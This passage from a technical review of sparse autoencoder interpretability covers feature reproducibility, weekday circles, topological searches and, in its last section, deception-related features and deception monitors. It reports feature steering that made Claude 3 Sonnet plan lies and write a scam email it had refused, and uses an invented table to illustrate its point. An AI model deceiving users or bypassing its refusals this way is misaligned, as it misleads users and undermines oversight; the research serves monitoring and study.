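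### Random transformers and nearly random decoders

Shuffled labels and random vectors also can't show whether a cluster comes from what the model learned or from SAE training, because they remove the effects of both. A stronger control is to train the SAE as usual on an untrained model.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model explain 100 features from each SAE. The explanations scored about as well as those for the trained model at the largest size, but worse at the smallest. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control, where a token received a new random vector each time it occurred.

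This is probably because text itself is sparse and structured, and even a random network preserves some of that. However, the random models' features were simpler. In later layers, they still mostly responded to one token or a few, while the trained models' features responded to a wider range.

The result from Heap and colleagues, who did not study clusters, implies that a random transformer would have features for curly brackets, semicolons and the word "return". These features would be active in the same blocks because programmers use them together, so spectral clustering would very probably find a code lobe. Such a lobe would therefore mainly reflect the text, and only its match with decoder geometry could be evidence about the model.

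The most useful control to add to *The Geometry of Concepts* would be to repeat its two tests on such a dictionary. In one of Heap and colleagues' versions, even the vectors that represent the input tokens are random, so brackets and semicolons start out unrelated. If the lobes still matched the decoder clusters in that version, the match would have to come from the SAE or from the way random layers mix neighbouring tokens.

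Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained model and restricted the SAEs. In one version, every decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, these SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for unrestricted ones, and did as well on a test of editing facts. An ordinary SAE also reached most of its final accuracy after 5% of training, when most of its decoder vectors had barely changed direction.

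The similar editing scores may reflect the test as much as the SAEs. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard set of SAE tests and found two unfit for use and the others noisy and poor at telling better SAEs from worse ones.

Decoder vectors that remain close to their random initialisation can still form clear clusters. A vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to that direction. If this component pointed the same way for every feature in a lobe, any two of the features would have a cosine similarity of about 0.36, even though most of each vector was left over from initialisation. The lobe could then be more trustworthy than any single feature in it.

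### How many features come back

Retraining an SAE from a new random start shows which features depend on that start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two such SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They called a feature shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* applies the same threshold to decoder vectors only, but its main experiment uses 96 SAEs, so it can estimate how often each feature reappears.

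| Source | Model and SAE | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features | 30% shared by two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 33,000 features | 42% shared by two runs |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2, 16,000 features, exactly 64 active per token | 52% in at least 95% of runs, 10% in at most 5% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2, 16,000 features, sparsity penalty, about 62 active | 81% in at least 95% of runs, 0.3% in at most 5% |

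The last row shows that the SAE's design greatly affects repeatability, although the more repeatable SAE reconstructs activations less accurately. Larger dictionaries are less repeatable, and longer training helps only up to a point. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of features still appeared in only one run, and many of these had good explanations.

Recurrence does detect the problem that Heap and colleagues found. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained SAEs on a random GPT-2 and found that the explanations still scored well, but the share of stable features fell sharply. The choice of baseline matters here too. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares retrained dictionaries with random ones. In some short training runs, reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the similarity between decoder vectors from different runs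 was within 1.5% of that expected of random dictionaries.

A graph built from one dictionary has the same instability. If 42% of features recur after retraining, independently of one another, both ends of an edge recur for about 18% of edges. If 30% recur, this falls to 9%. Even at 42%, all the features in a family of seven recur together in only about one in 430 retrainings. Recurrence is probably not independent, since stable features are active more than twice as often as unstable ones and account for most of the reconstruction, so some regions of a graph should recur much more often than others. Colouring each node by the share of its features that recur would show which regions are stable.

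Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. If SAEs from two layers give similar maps, part of the similarity may come from the shared seed, so comparing layers can't replace retraining with different seeds.

Counting matched features may also be too strict. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a feature whose closest counterparts in two other runs had cosine similarities of only 0.65 and 0.79 with it, although all three were most active on the same kind of text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a more general explanation. It uses artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Retrained SAEs nearly always found the other 80. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets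 of vectors describe a plane equally well. The unstable features of different runs also occupied much the same subspace in the GPT-2 dictionaries.

A region of the dictionary can therefore be reproducible even if its points are not, which matters for any concept that occupies a plane, such as the days of the week. To test whether a lobe is reproducible without matching individual features, an analyst could run the same text through two dictionaries, record the most active lobe in each block of text, and compute the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the two sets of labels. Li and colleagues' naming step already labels blocks this way for one dictionary.

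### Meaning, token identity or architecture

A cluster that appears in every run may still not reflect shared meaning. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants. In layer 0 of GPT-2, these features had an average cosine similarity of 0.103 with one another, 4.7 times the average for other features. They were almost never active together, and their decoder vectors were close to the model's input vectors for the words. Token identity therefore explains this cluster better than shared meaning or co-activation. Such features were rare, at 1.5% of the number of features in a layer, and 91% of them were in layer 0, so they are unlikely to explain the lobes in layer 12 of another model.

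Word identity also affects co-activation. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) counts features that respond to an ambiguous word without distinguishing its two senses. Depending on the layer, they made up 18% to 33% of the features active on the word, and a dictionary four times the size had about as many. A graph based on co-activation at single tokens could therefore link features for money to features for rivers through the word "bank". This is less of a problem for Li and colleagues' blocks of 256 tokens, because co-activation within a block mostly reflects the topic of the passage.

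The best evidence that features cluster by meaning comes from features for informal language that are active in several languages, since the tokens mostly differ between languages. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.065 among these features in one layer, compared with 0.0007 among random features. The group is real but very loose, with an average similarity equivalent to an angle of about 86 degrees, and a graph that connects only close neighbours would miss the group. A fairer baseline than random features would be another set active across the same languages, such as features for questions or dates.

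The tightness of a group also depends on the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares 22 features for words that begin with "a" or with particular pairs of letters such as "ac". Their median cosine similarity was 0.144 in a dictionary of about 33,000 features and 0.008 in one of about 131,000, which also had twice as many features active per token. A map of the smaller dictionary might therefore show a spelling cluster that is absent from a map of the larger one.

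Training can produce the association that Li and colleagues measured even when the sparsity setting is right. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses a toy model in which all the true concepts are orthogonal. If two concepts occur together often enough, even the best SAE under a sparsity limit merges them into one feature. A dictionary with one feature for the equal mixture and another for one of the concepts alone would then have two decoder vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.71, although the concepts themselves have a similarity of 0.

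Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs with a free encoder on Pythia-160M. In these SAEs, the overlaps between co-active features, positive and negative together, amounted to 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstruction. Li and colleagues' SAE also has a free encoder, so their tests would be worth repeating on an SAE with shared encoder and decoder vectors, which push co-active features towards right angles.

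The decoder vectors in a cluster often share a space with fewer dimensions than there are vectors. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides the number of features in each cluster by the number of dimensions needed for 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral-7B. Equally spaced vectors with no special structure already give a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, because only about 80% of the dimensions are needed to account for 80% of their variance. The GPT-2 result is clearly above that range, and the Mistral result is only slightly above it. Cosine similarity can miss concepts that lie along a curve, so clusters found this way are not a complete list of the groups of vectors that share a smaller space.

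Comparing an SAE's output with its input activations is a more direct way to separate the model's structure from the SAE's. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, say it is unclear whether the model or the SAE gives concepts their structure. They clustered tokens for months, weekdays and chemical elements in three models, once by the raw activations and once by the SAE's feature activations. They rotated and rescaled one set of cluster centres to fit the other and measured the mismatch, which is 0 for identical arrangements. The mismatch was 0.15 to 0.30 for weekdays, 0.40 to 0.61 for months and 0.53 to 0.63 for chemical elements.

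The SAE thus seems to have rearranged months and elements a good deal and weekdays much less. But the weekday tokens formed only six to nine clusters, compared with 17 to 27 for the other concepts, and a few points in 50 dimensions are easier to align by rotation than twenty are. The researchers also used UMAP to reduce both sets of data to 50 dimensions, so UMAP's distortion may account for some of the mismatch.

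## Searches for circles and other curved shapes

The days of the week are an easier target for topology than lobes because researchers know in advance what shape to expect. In 2024, researchers used SAEs and looked through hundreds of plots to find a weekday circle inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The circle is still the best-known concept manifold, a curved, low-dimensional shape along which a model represents a graded or cyclic concept. Persistent homology, which is designed to detect loops, did not find the circle when someone tried it on GPT-2 in place of looking through plots.

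### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need two or more dimensions. A circle qualifies because it can't be split into parts that vary independently or parts that are active only one at a time. Latitude and longitude don't qualify, because they vary independently and could be two separate concepts. Breeds of dog don't qualify either if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

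Their search had three steps:

1. Cluster the features of an SAE by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors.
2. For each cluster, rebuild the activation vectors from that cluster's features alone, skipping tokens on which none of them is active. This gives one activation cloud per cluster.
3. Project each cloud onto pairs of principal components and look at the plots.

Engels et al. (2024) divided the roughly 25,000 features of a public sparse autoencoder (SAE) for GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 of them. Three clusters formed circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs with 65,536 features each. They linked every feature to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected component as a cluster.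 This gave about 2,700 clusters for layer 8. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found the days and the months again, but no other obvious example.

The cut-off of 0.5 affects what this method can find. A much lower cut-off merged the weekday features with many others in one huge cluster, and a much higher one separated them from each other. Seven vectors evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, so they stay together at 0.5. Five have a similarity of only 0.31 and would be separated. Seven would also be separated if half of each vector's squared length lay in a direction that the others didn't share. The method is therefore better at finding circles that the SAE has divided finely, which may be one reason it found so few. Engels and colleagues say they don't know whether such shapes are rare, whether the clustering missed them, or whether they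 failed to recognise some of the shapes they saw.

They also tried an automatic score that combines how strongly the two coordinates of a cloud depend on each other, however one rotates the axes, with how few of the points fit into a narrow band. The days came 9th out of 1,000 clusters, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the same two measures another way, the months came 105th. A topological score would have to beat these ranks to be worth the extra computation.

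### Interventions on the circle

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, respectively. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

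In Mistral and Llama, the researchers found the circle in the activations on the day's token and moved the activation's position on it from one day to another. They replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation vector from a question about the other day. When they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, the angle largely determined which day Mistral named.

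In these experiments, the circle came from a probe fitted to labelled weekdays. A further test on Mistral instead used the plane that SAE clustering had found in layer 8, with labels only to place the circle within it. In layer 8, this plane had a somewhat weaker effect than the ordinary probe (the average score difference between the old and new answers was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe, where lower is better). In layer 6, the SAE plane still worked, at −2.32, while the probe from layer 8 had no effect. This is good evidence that clustering features can find a shape with a causal role. Because the intervention averaged out everything else, the test shows that the circle is enough to convey the day, but the model may also store the day elsewhere.

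In the SAE plots, the weekday tokens sat in clumps at the corners of a heptagon, with little or nothing between them. As the ball mapper example showed, seven clumps can leave the ring open no matter how many tokens they contain. But when the researchers gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activations moved from Monday towards Tuesday. An analyst can therefore fill the gaps between the clumps by choosing phrases like this one.

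### A search with ring scores

In *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, Siddharth Setlur tried to replace the manual inspection with barcodes. Besides saving time, barcodes could find loops that don't show up in plots of two components. Setlur clustered the features of a pre-trained GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 groups and ran one million tokens from the Pile through the model. Setlur then computed a barcode for each group's activation cloud, using the cloud's first 20 principal components.

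To rank the barcodes, Setlur used ring scores from Maggs, Youssef and colleagues, in *CocycleHunter*, a tool that looks for sets of genes with circular patterns of activity in single cells. A ring score is high when one loop dominates the barcode. There are two versions, which measure a loop born at bᵢ and dying at dᵢ in different ways:

pᵢ = dᵢ − bᵢ (diameter score)

πᵢ = dᵢ / bᵢ (ratio score)

In both versions, the longest-lived loop raises the score and the others lower it. The diameter score is scaled by the diameter of the cloud, so a small ring can score as well as a large one. The ratio score is scaled by the largest ratio, π₀. The perfect week in the earlier example has a single loop, with p₀ = 1.082 and π₀ = 2.25.

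None of the clusters was recognisably about weekdays or months. Cluster 426 had small p-values on both scores, but its barcode had three longer bars instead of one, and its plots showed several small cycles. Its features were mostly active on a capital "E" at the start of a document, as in "Evaluation" or "Eucereon setosa". Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the theme "Truncated text beginnings", with a confidence of 8 out of 10. Cluster 848 had one feature for commas in dates and another for numbers in legal citations. A second way of clustering the features gave similar results.

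The two scores also disagreed. Under the second clustering, three of the five clusters that ranked as the best rings by ratio score had a diameter score of 0.0000, which indicates no dominant ring.

### What the p-values measure

The p-values are hard to interpret because, according to the post, Setlur used the scores of all the clusters as the null distribution. If so, a p-value is only a cluster's rank among the other clusters, and about 50 of 1,000 clusters would fall below 0.05 whether the clouds were all pure noise or all perfect circles.

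The published numbers fit this description. Every p-value is a multiple of 1/201, as it would be if each score were compared with 200 reference scores, though the post doesn't say how these were chosen. In each table the p-values fall steadily as the scores rise, so all the clusters seem to share one reference set. On the ratio score, three of the 1,000 clusters scored higher than all 200 reference scores. About five would do so by chance if the reference set were a random sample of the clusters.

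A real null distribution would need clouds without rings. An analyst could make these by shifting each feature's activations along the text, as described earlier. Even a better null might not be enough. Shao (2026) dropped p-values and several quality scores from *sctopo*, a package for finding loops in single-cell data, because they did not separate real loops from technical ones on real data.

### Why the circle did not appear

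Setlur thinks the inputs are more likely to be at fault than the method. One million tokens may be too few, and many features shared nearly the same top tokens, which suggests undersampling. Choosing tokens with strong activations might also give cleaner point clouds. Setlur also offers the explanation that Engels and colleagues trained SAEs for the purpose, but they did this only for Mistral. Their GPT-2 circles also came from a pre-trained SAE.

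Setlur found no weekday cluster, so persistent homology could not have detected the weekday ring. A better test would compute ring scores for the clusters that Engels and colleagues identified and see where the three circles rank.

Even then, the diameter score might miss them, because the weekday cloud is closer to a cone than to a ring. Engels and colleagues noticed that the first principal component of these clouds measures how strongly the features are active, and that the circle widens as this strength grows. They saw the circle by plotting the second component against the third. A barcode of all 20 components also includes the strength, and a full cone has no loop, since any ring on its surface can slide to the tip and shrink to a point.

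Suppose the weekday tokens have every strength from a tenth of the maximum to the maximum. The loop then closes around the narrow end, so it is born at 0.087 instead of 0.868 and dies at 0.195 instead of 1.950. Its bar is a tenth as long, while the cloud is as wide as before. The ratio of death to birth is still 2.25, but noise can easily hide a loop this small. A simple remedy is to divide each point by its length before computing distances, which turns the cone back into a ring.

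Persistent homology detects cycles in neural networks when the points are well chosen. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime such as 197, where counting past 196 returns to 0. They computed barcodes from the vectors the network learned for the 197 numbers. In a transformer, the longest loop had a persistence of about 0.08 while the network was only memorising its training examples, and between 0.20 and 0.25 once it began to answer new questions correctly. When they shuffled at least 20% of the training labels, the network never learned to generalise, and they report that the topological signal disappears. Theory predicted a cycle here, and every point in the cloud belonged to it, whereas in a feature dictionary someone first has to find the right few features among tens of thousands.

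### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE can represent the same circle in several ways, and each calls for a different search. Usha Bhalla, Thomas Fel and colleagues analyze these representations in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026). They model an activation vector as the sum of a few points, each from a different manifold. One point might give the day of the week and another the temperature. They distinguish three regimes.

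In capture, a small fixed group of features represents the whole manifold. If the manifold occupies k dimensions, there is a group S of at most k features such that

‖x − Σ_{i in S} fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on the manifold. All the features in the group are active together, and their relative strengths give the position.

In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold. For example, one feature is active for Monday and another for Tuesday, and the two are rarely active together.

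In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches. Several are active at every point, but no small group is enough for the whole manifold.

Sparsity tends to push SAEs away from capture, in which a few features together represent the whole shape. Engels and colleagues trained tiny SAEs on a single circle. With only two features, the SAE had to keep both active on every point, and it used its constant term to shift the circle because activations can't be negative. With ten features, it spread them around the circle and activated only some at a time, which lowered the sparsity loss from 1.93 to about 1.27.

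Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal encoder would capture a manifold if k features span the manifold's dimensions, the reconstruction is accurate, and every pair of features in the dictionary has an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, this limit is 1/3. Large dictionaries are unlikely to stay below this limit, because feature splitting produces groups of features that point in similar directions.

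They tested the theory on artificial data with 48 planted shapes, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Every data point was the sum of points from four shapes in a 128-dimensional space. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 features and allowed between 3 and 25 of them to be active at once. Capture worked best between these extremes, because unrelated shapes shared features when few could be active, and several redundant features were active at each point when many could be.

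The exact optimal number of active features is less clear. The paper reports that its capture score peaks near four, but the features separated cleanly into one group per shape only with about 8 to 16 active. The higher range is easier to understand because each shape occupies one to four dimensions, so capturing four shapes at once takes ten or eleven features on average.

### Manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B

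The same team then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with about 33,000 or 66,000 features. They used simple prompts to map nine manifolds, including weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours. For several of these manifolds, moving an activation along the manifold changed the model's answers smoothly, for example from "cold" towards "hot".

None of the SAE types achieved capture. For each manifold, the researchers picked features one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which is a sign of dilution. For the years, most SAEs had some features that followed the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that followed the decade. Someone who read only the features' labels would probably not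 guess that together they form a single curve.

The manifolds were more reproducible than the features. Decoder vectors from different SAEs matched poorly, but the SAEs' activations on points of the same manifold agreed closely. This fits the earlier finding that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same subspace.

Of the nine shapes the paper describes, only the circle of weekdays has a loop, so a perfect version of Setlur's search for loops would have found one manifold out of nine. The paper describes the years as a helix, the colours as a bowl-shaped surface, the places as a tree, and the other five as lines or similar one-dimensional scales. Mapper can draw lines and branches as well as loops, but it also tends to draw a line when the lens varies smoothly across a shapeless cloud.

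### Ising couplings

To find which features belong to the same manifold, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics, where it describes magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active on a token and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity s the probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together, and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active, after taking all the other features into account. It is zero exactly when the two are independent given the rest. If a feature for sport explains why features for football and tennis are active together, the coupling between those two can be zero even though they are correlated.

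With only two features, the coupling has a simple formula. In terms of the four counts used for the phi coefficient, it is

J = ¼ log( m₁₁ m₀₀ / (m₁₀ m₀₁) )

In the earlier example, the features for lies in novels (A) and the punctuation of dialogue (C) have a coupling of 1.67. Suppose that A and the feature for false company accounts (B) share one document out of 1,000, instead of the ten expected by chance. Their phi coefficient is −0.10, which looks negligible beside the 0.89 for A and C, but their coupling is −0.63, which clearly indicates that they occur together less often than chance predicts.

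Correlation is especially poor at detecting that two rare features tend not to be active together. If seven weekday features are each active on one token in 1,000 and never together, each pair has a phi coefficient of −0.001. This puts them 1.415 apart in the co-activation cloud, while two unrelated features are 1.414 apart. A Mapper graph or barcode based on token-level correlations would therefore show a week split perfectly into one feature per day as seven unrelated features.

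After fitting the couplings, the researchers grouped tightly coupled features into communities, ignoring the signs of the couplings. They kept a community if a few principal components accounted for most of its variation. Within a community, these signs then indicate the regime. They are mostly positive in capture, mostly negative in shattering, and mixed in dilution.

On one SAE for Llama, this produced the groups for temperature, colours and political bias mentioned earlier. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The researchers don't list weekdays among the recovered groups. They call the approach unreliable in general and "a workaround, not a solution", because features that respond to several things blur the couplings. They also don't report how many communities the same procedure finds in shuffled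 activations.

Detecting negative couplings requires a lot of text. The SAE had 32,768 features, of which 64 were active on an average token, so a typical feature was active on one token in 512. Two unrelated features with this frequency would both be active on about four tokens in a million. By chance, about 2% of such pairs would never be active together in a million tokens, and there are 537 million pairs. Ten million tokens would be enough for typical features, but two features that are each ten times rarer would need a billion.

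### The comparison of similarity measures

Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one feature is active given that another is) grouped features better than decoder cosine similarity did, but the test was small. It used the top three features for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature), which gives 36 pairs of features, only nine of them within a manifold.

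The selection of features may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers choose features one at a time, each for the variance that the previous ones left unexplained. A feature that points in nearly the same direction as an earlier choice explains little new variance, so this procedure favours dissimilar decoder vectors. If the nine features were chosen this way, their low cosine similarities are partly a result of the selection. The prompts could also have helped the measures that performed best. Each manifold had its own sentence template, and features active on the same template will tend to be active together even if they are unrelated to the manifold.

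The theoretical case against cosine similarity is stronger than the evidence from the test. Features that span a plane can be at right angles to each other under capture, and features on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions under shattering. Engels and colleagues expected cosine similarity to work because an SAE with many features on one circle places neighbouring features close together, and it worked for weekdays in two models. But they could find only the circles that this clustering detects, so their results don't show how many it misses.

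The failure also doesn't contradict the agreement between co-activation and decoder geometry in *The Geometry of Concepts*, which concerned lobes with thousands of features. A measure can separate code from prose at that scale even if it can't identify the three features that belong to the colours. Li and colleagues also counted co-activation in blocks of 256 tokens, which often contain the names of several weekdays, while the couplings depend on single tokens, which almost never contain more than one.

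### Which distance to use

The best distance depends on the purpose. For a broad map of topics, decoder cosine similarity or co-activation within documents is reasonable. For finding the members of one manifold, couplings or conditional co-activation on single tokens seem to work best, though the evidence comes mainly from one SAE. Conditional co-activation works only if the features overlap, because under pure shattering it is close to zero for features on the same manifold as well as for unrelated features.

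Couplings should be used to select the features but not to compute the distances for the barcode. When the week is perfectly shattered into one feature per day, Monday's coupling to Thursday is as strong as its coupling to Tuesday. If distance depends only on coupling strength, all seven features are equally far apart, so every triangle fills in at once and no loop appears. The order of the days can be recovered from the activation cloud if some tokens fall between the days. The most promising procedure is therefore to group features by their couplings, rebuild the activations from each group, scale the points to equal length and only then compute a barcode. Bhalla and colleagues did the first two steps but examined the shapes with principal component analysis.

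Applying persistent homology directly to decoder vectors could work for another kind of dictionary, in which each feature is a sample point on the manifold and reconstructions are weighted averages of these points. If the points cover the manifold densely enough, their Vietoris–Rips complex has the same loops and voids as the manifold. But Bhalla and colleagues show that this fails when several manifolds are active at once. If every activation combines a day with a month, each point has to represent a combination such as a Monday in June. The points then cover a torus, and the circle of days and the circle of months don't appear separately.

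### Featurizers that learn groups

Another option is to learn the groups during training, so that nobody has to find them afterwards. In June 2026, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, presented block-sparse featurizers, a variant of the SAE whose basic unit is a block of several directions. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g

where D_g contains the directions of block g and z_g is a short list of coordinates, which may be negative. In the simplest version, only the blocks with the largest ‖z_g‖ stay active. This length indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the direction of z_g gives the position on its manifold. The penalty for using another block doesn't depend on how the point moves within it, so there is less reason to shatter a circle.

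On artificial sums of planted shapes, the best-matching block recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape on average, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The comparison is partly unfair because a single SAE feature standing in for a whole block could never reproduce a circle, however well the SAE as a whole represented it. Comparing blocks with groups of SAE features found through couplings would be more informative.

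The results on real models all come from vision and image generation. In DINOv3, a vision model, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they could use up to 16. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, a single block represented curves at all angles as one closed loop, where researchers had previously found separate neurons and SAE features for different angles. Fel and colleagues also found blocks in DINOv3 that tracked a scene's brightness and shadows regardless of the object in it. They suspect that blocks would suit language less well. SMixAE, a related design intended for language models, recovered about 71% of the variance on their artificial data, and 85% after they changed it to work more like their own design.

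If blocks work for language models, they would remove the hardest part of the search for circles, which is deciding which features belong together. Analysts would still have to identify the shape inside each block, as Fel and colleagues did with principal component analysis, UMAP and a self-organising map. A block with three dimensions can be plotted directly. For one with 16, a barcode would be a useful check on whether a ring in a UMAP picture is real. It should be more reliable there than in a decoder cloud, because the block has few dimensions and the analyst can collect as many points as they want. The blocks would still form a large unordered dictionary. Mapping them would require a distance between subspaces instead of between single directions, and would raise the same questions about null models and retraining.

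## Do features for deception and danger form groups?

No published study appears to have used Mapper or persistent homology to search a feature dictionary for safety-relevant groups. Researchers have computed barcodes for the activations of attacked models, but the points in that work represent inputs, not features. The closest work on a dictionary is the ball mapper tool that Yan and colleagues built for Gemma-2-2b. Its concept lists cover only everyday objects and academic subjects, but users can load their own lists, so they could try it on deception or weapons. Current evidence on whether safety-relevant features form groups comes from nearest neighbours, UMAP plots, steering experiments and audits.

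### What a deception cluster might contain

Suppose a map did show a cluster of features with labels about deception. These could be topic features, which are active on text about deception, such as a novel about a con artist. They could be tracking features, which are active while the model itself deceives someone, whatever the subject. Or they could be causal features, whose removal would make the model deceive less often. A feature can be all three, but an overseer has to know which it is. A monitor needs tracking features, because a monitor built from topic features would raise an alarm whenever a user asked for help with a crime novel. Suppressing features prevents lies only if the features are causal.

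A test that separates topic features from tracking features has to vary the subject and the behaviour independently. If the lies are mostly about fraud and the honest answers are mostly about the weather, comparing them does not separate the two kinds of feature. The table gives invented results for two groups of features.

| Transcripts | Topic group active | Tracking group active |
|---|---|---|
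| Honest answers on everyday subjects | 5% | 5% |
| Honest answers about fraud | 90% | 5% |
| Lies on everyday subjects | 5% | 80% |
| Lies about fraud | 90% | 80% |

The middle rows show that the topic group misses 95% of everyday lies and raises a false alarm on 90% of honest answers about fraud. It would look like the better lie detector if we compared only the first and last rows.

The tracking group might still not cause any lies, because it could respond to something that accompanies lying, such as keeping a false story consistent. To find out, a researcher would switch the group off, count the lies, and do the same with random groups of similar size and activity. If the model normally lies in 60% of trials, and in 57% with either the tracking group or a random group off, the tracking group has no special role. If the rate fell to 20% only with the tracking group off, that would be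 good evidence that the group helps cause the lies, as long as the model still gave coherent answers.

How active a feature is can be a poor guide to how much it affects the model's answer, even in simple cases. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most.

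### Safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Besides the features for secrecy and treacherous turns, Templeton and colleagues found features for security holes in code, hidden backdoors, flattery, slurs, scam emails and biological weapons. They found most of them with well-chosen prompts, and some by looking up the nearest neighbours of a known feature.

Many of these features change the model's behaviour when researchers turn them up. At five times its normal maximum, the secrecy feature made the model plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. At ten times its maximum, the scam feature made it write a scam email that it had previously refused to write. These results show that the features can cause bad behaviour at unnatural strengths, but not that they are active when the model lies without this intervention. The passages that most strongly activate the feature for biding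 one's time come largely from stories of people waiting for revenge, so the feature at least represents that topic. The researchers say their work shows that many features are plausibly useful for safety, but not that any actually are.

Features for danger can also contribute to good behaviour. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the model's answer began "I cannot". The researchers estimated that the feature that contributed most to "cannot" was a general harm feature, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. An overseer who suppressed a cluster of such features might make the model more willing to help with crimes.

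The paper describes three neighbourhoods in detail, and only the one around the inner-conflict feature has much to do with deception. That feature made the model admit that it could not forget a word. Its neighbourhood does not split into clean clusters. A region about balancing trade-offs is near one about opposing principles and legal conflict, while emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are further away. Someone exploring the map from this feature would find dilemmas before lies. A separate feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer in the same test, and it would be easy to check whether it is a neighbour of the inner-conflict feature.

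The features listed under deception and power-seeking also come from two dictionaries. The secrecy feature is from the smallest dictionary, while the features for manipulation, treacherous turns and biding one's time are from the largest. Both dictionaries were trained on activations from the same layer, so their decoder vectors are comparable, but a map of either dictionary alone would leave out some of these features.

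### The clusters in SAFER

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit claim that safety-relevant features form clusters. They studied reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Theirs learned from about 102,000 preference pairs in two safety datasets. Each pair has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a reward model's activations, first on 100 million tokens of general text and then on the preference data. They added up each feature's activation over the chosen responses (h⁺) and over the rejected responses (h⁻), and computed a contrast score:

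sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, for relevance to safety. The researchers kept 32 features with the top rating and treated those with positive scores as safe and those with negative scores as unsafe.

They also drew UMAP plots of the decoder vectors for four models. They report that the safety-relevant features form "clear, coherent clusters", with a boundary between safe and unsafe features, and take this as a sign that safety has its own region in the feature space. But their selection of features, the second stage of SAE training and the UMAP projection could each have produced the same pattern.

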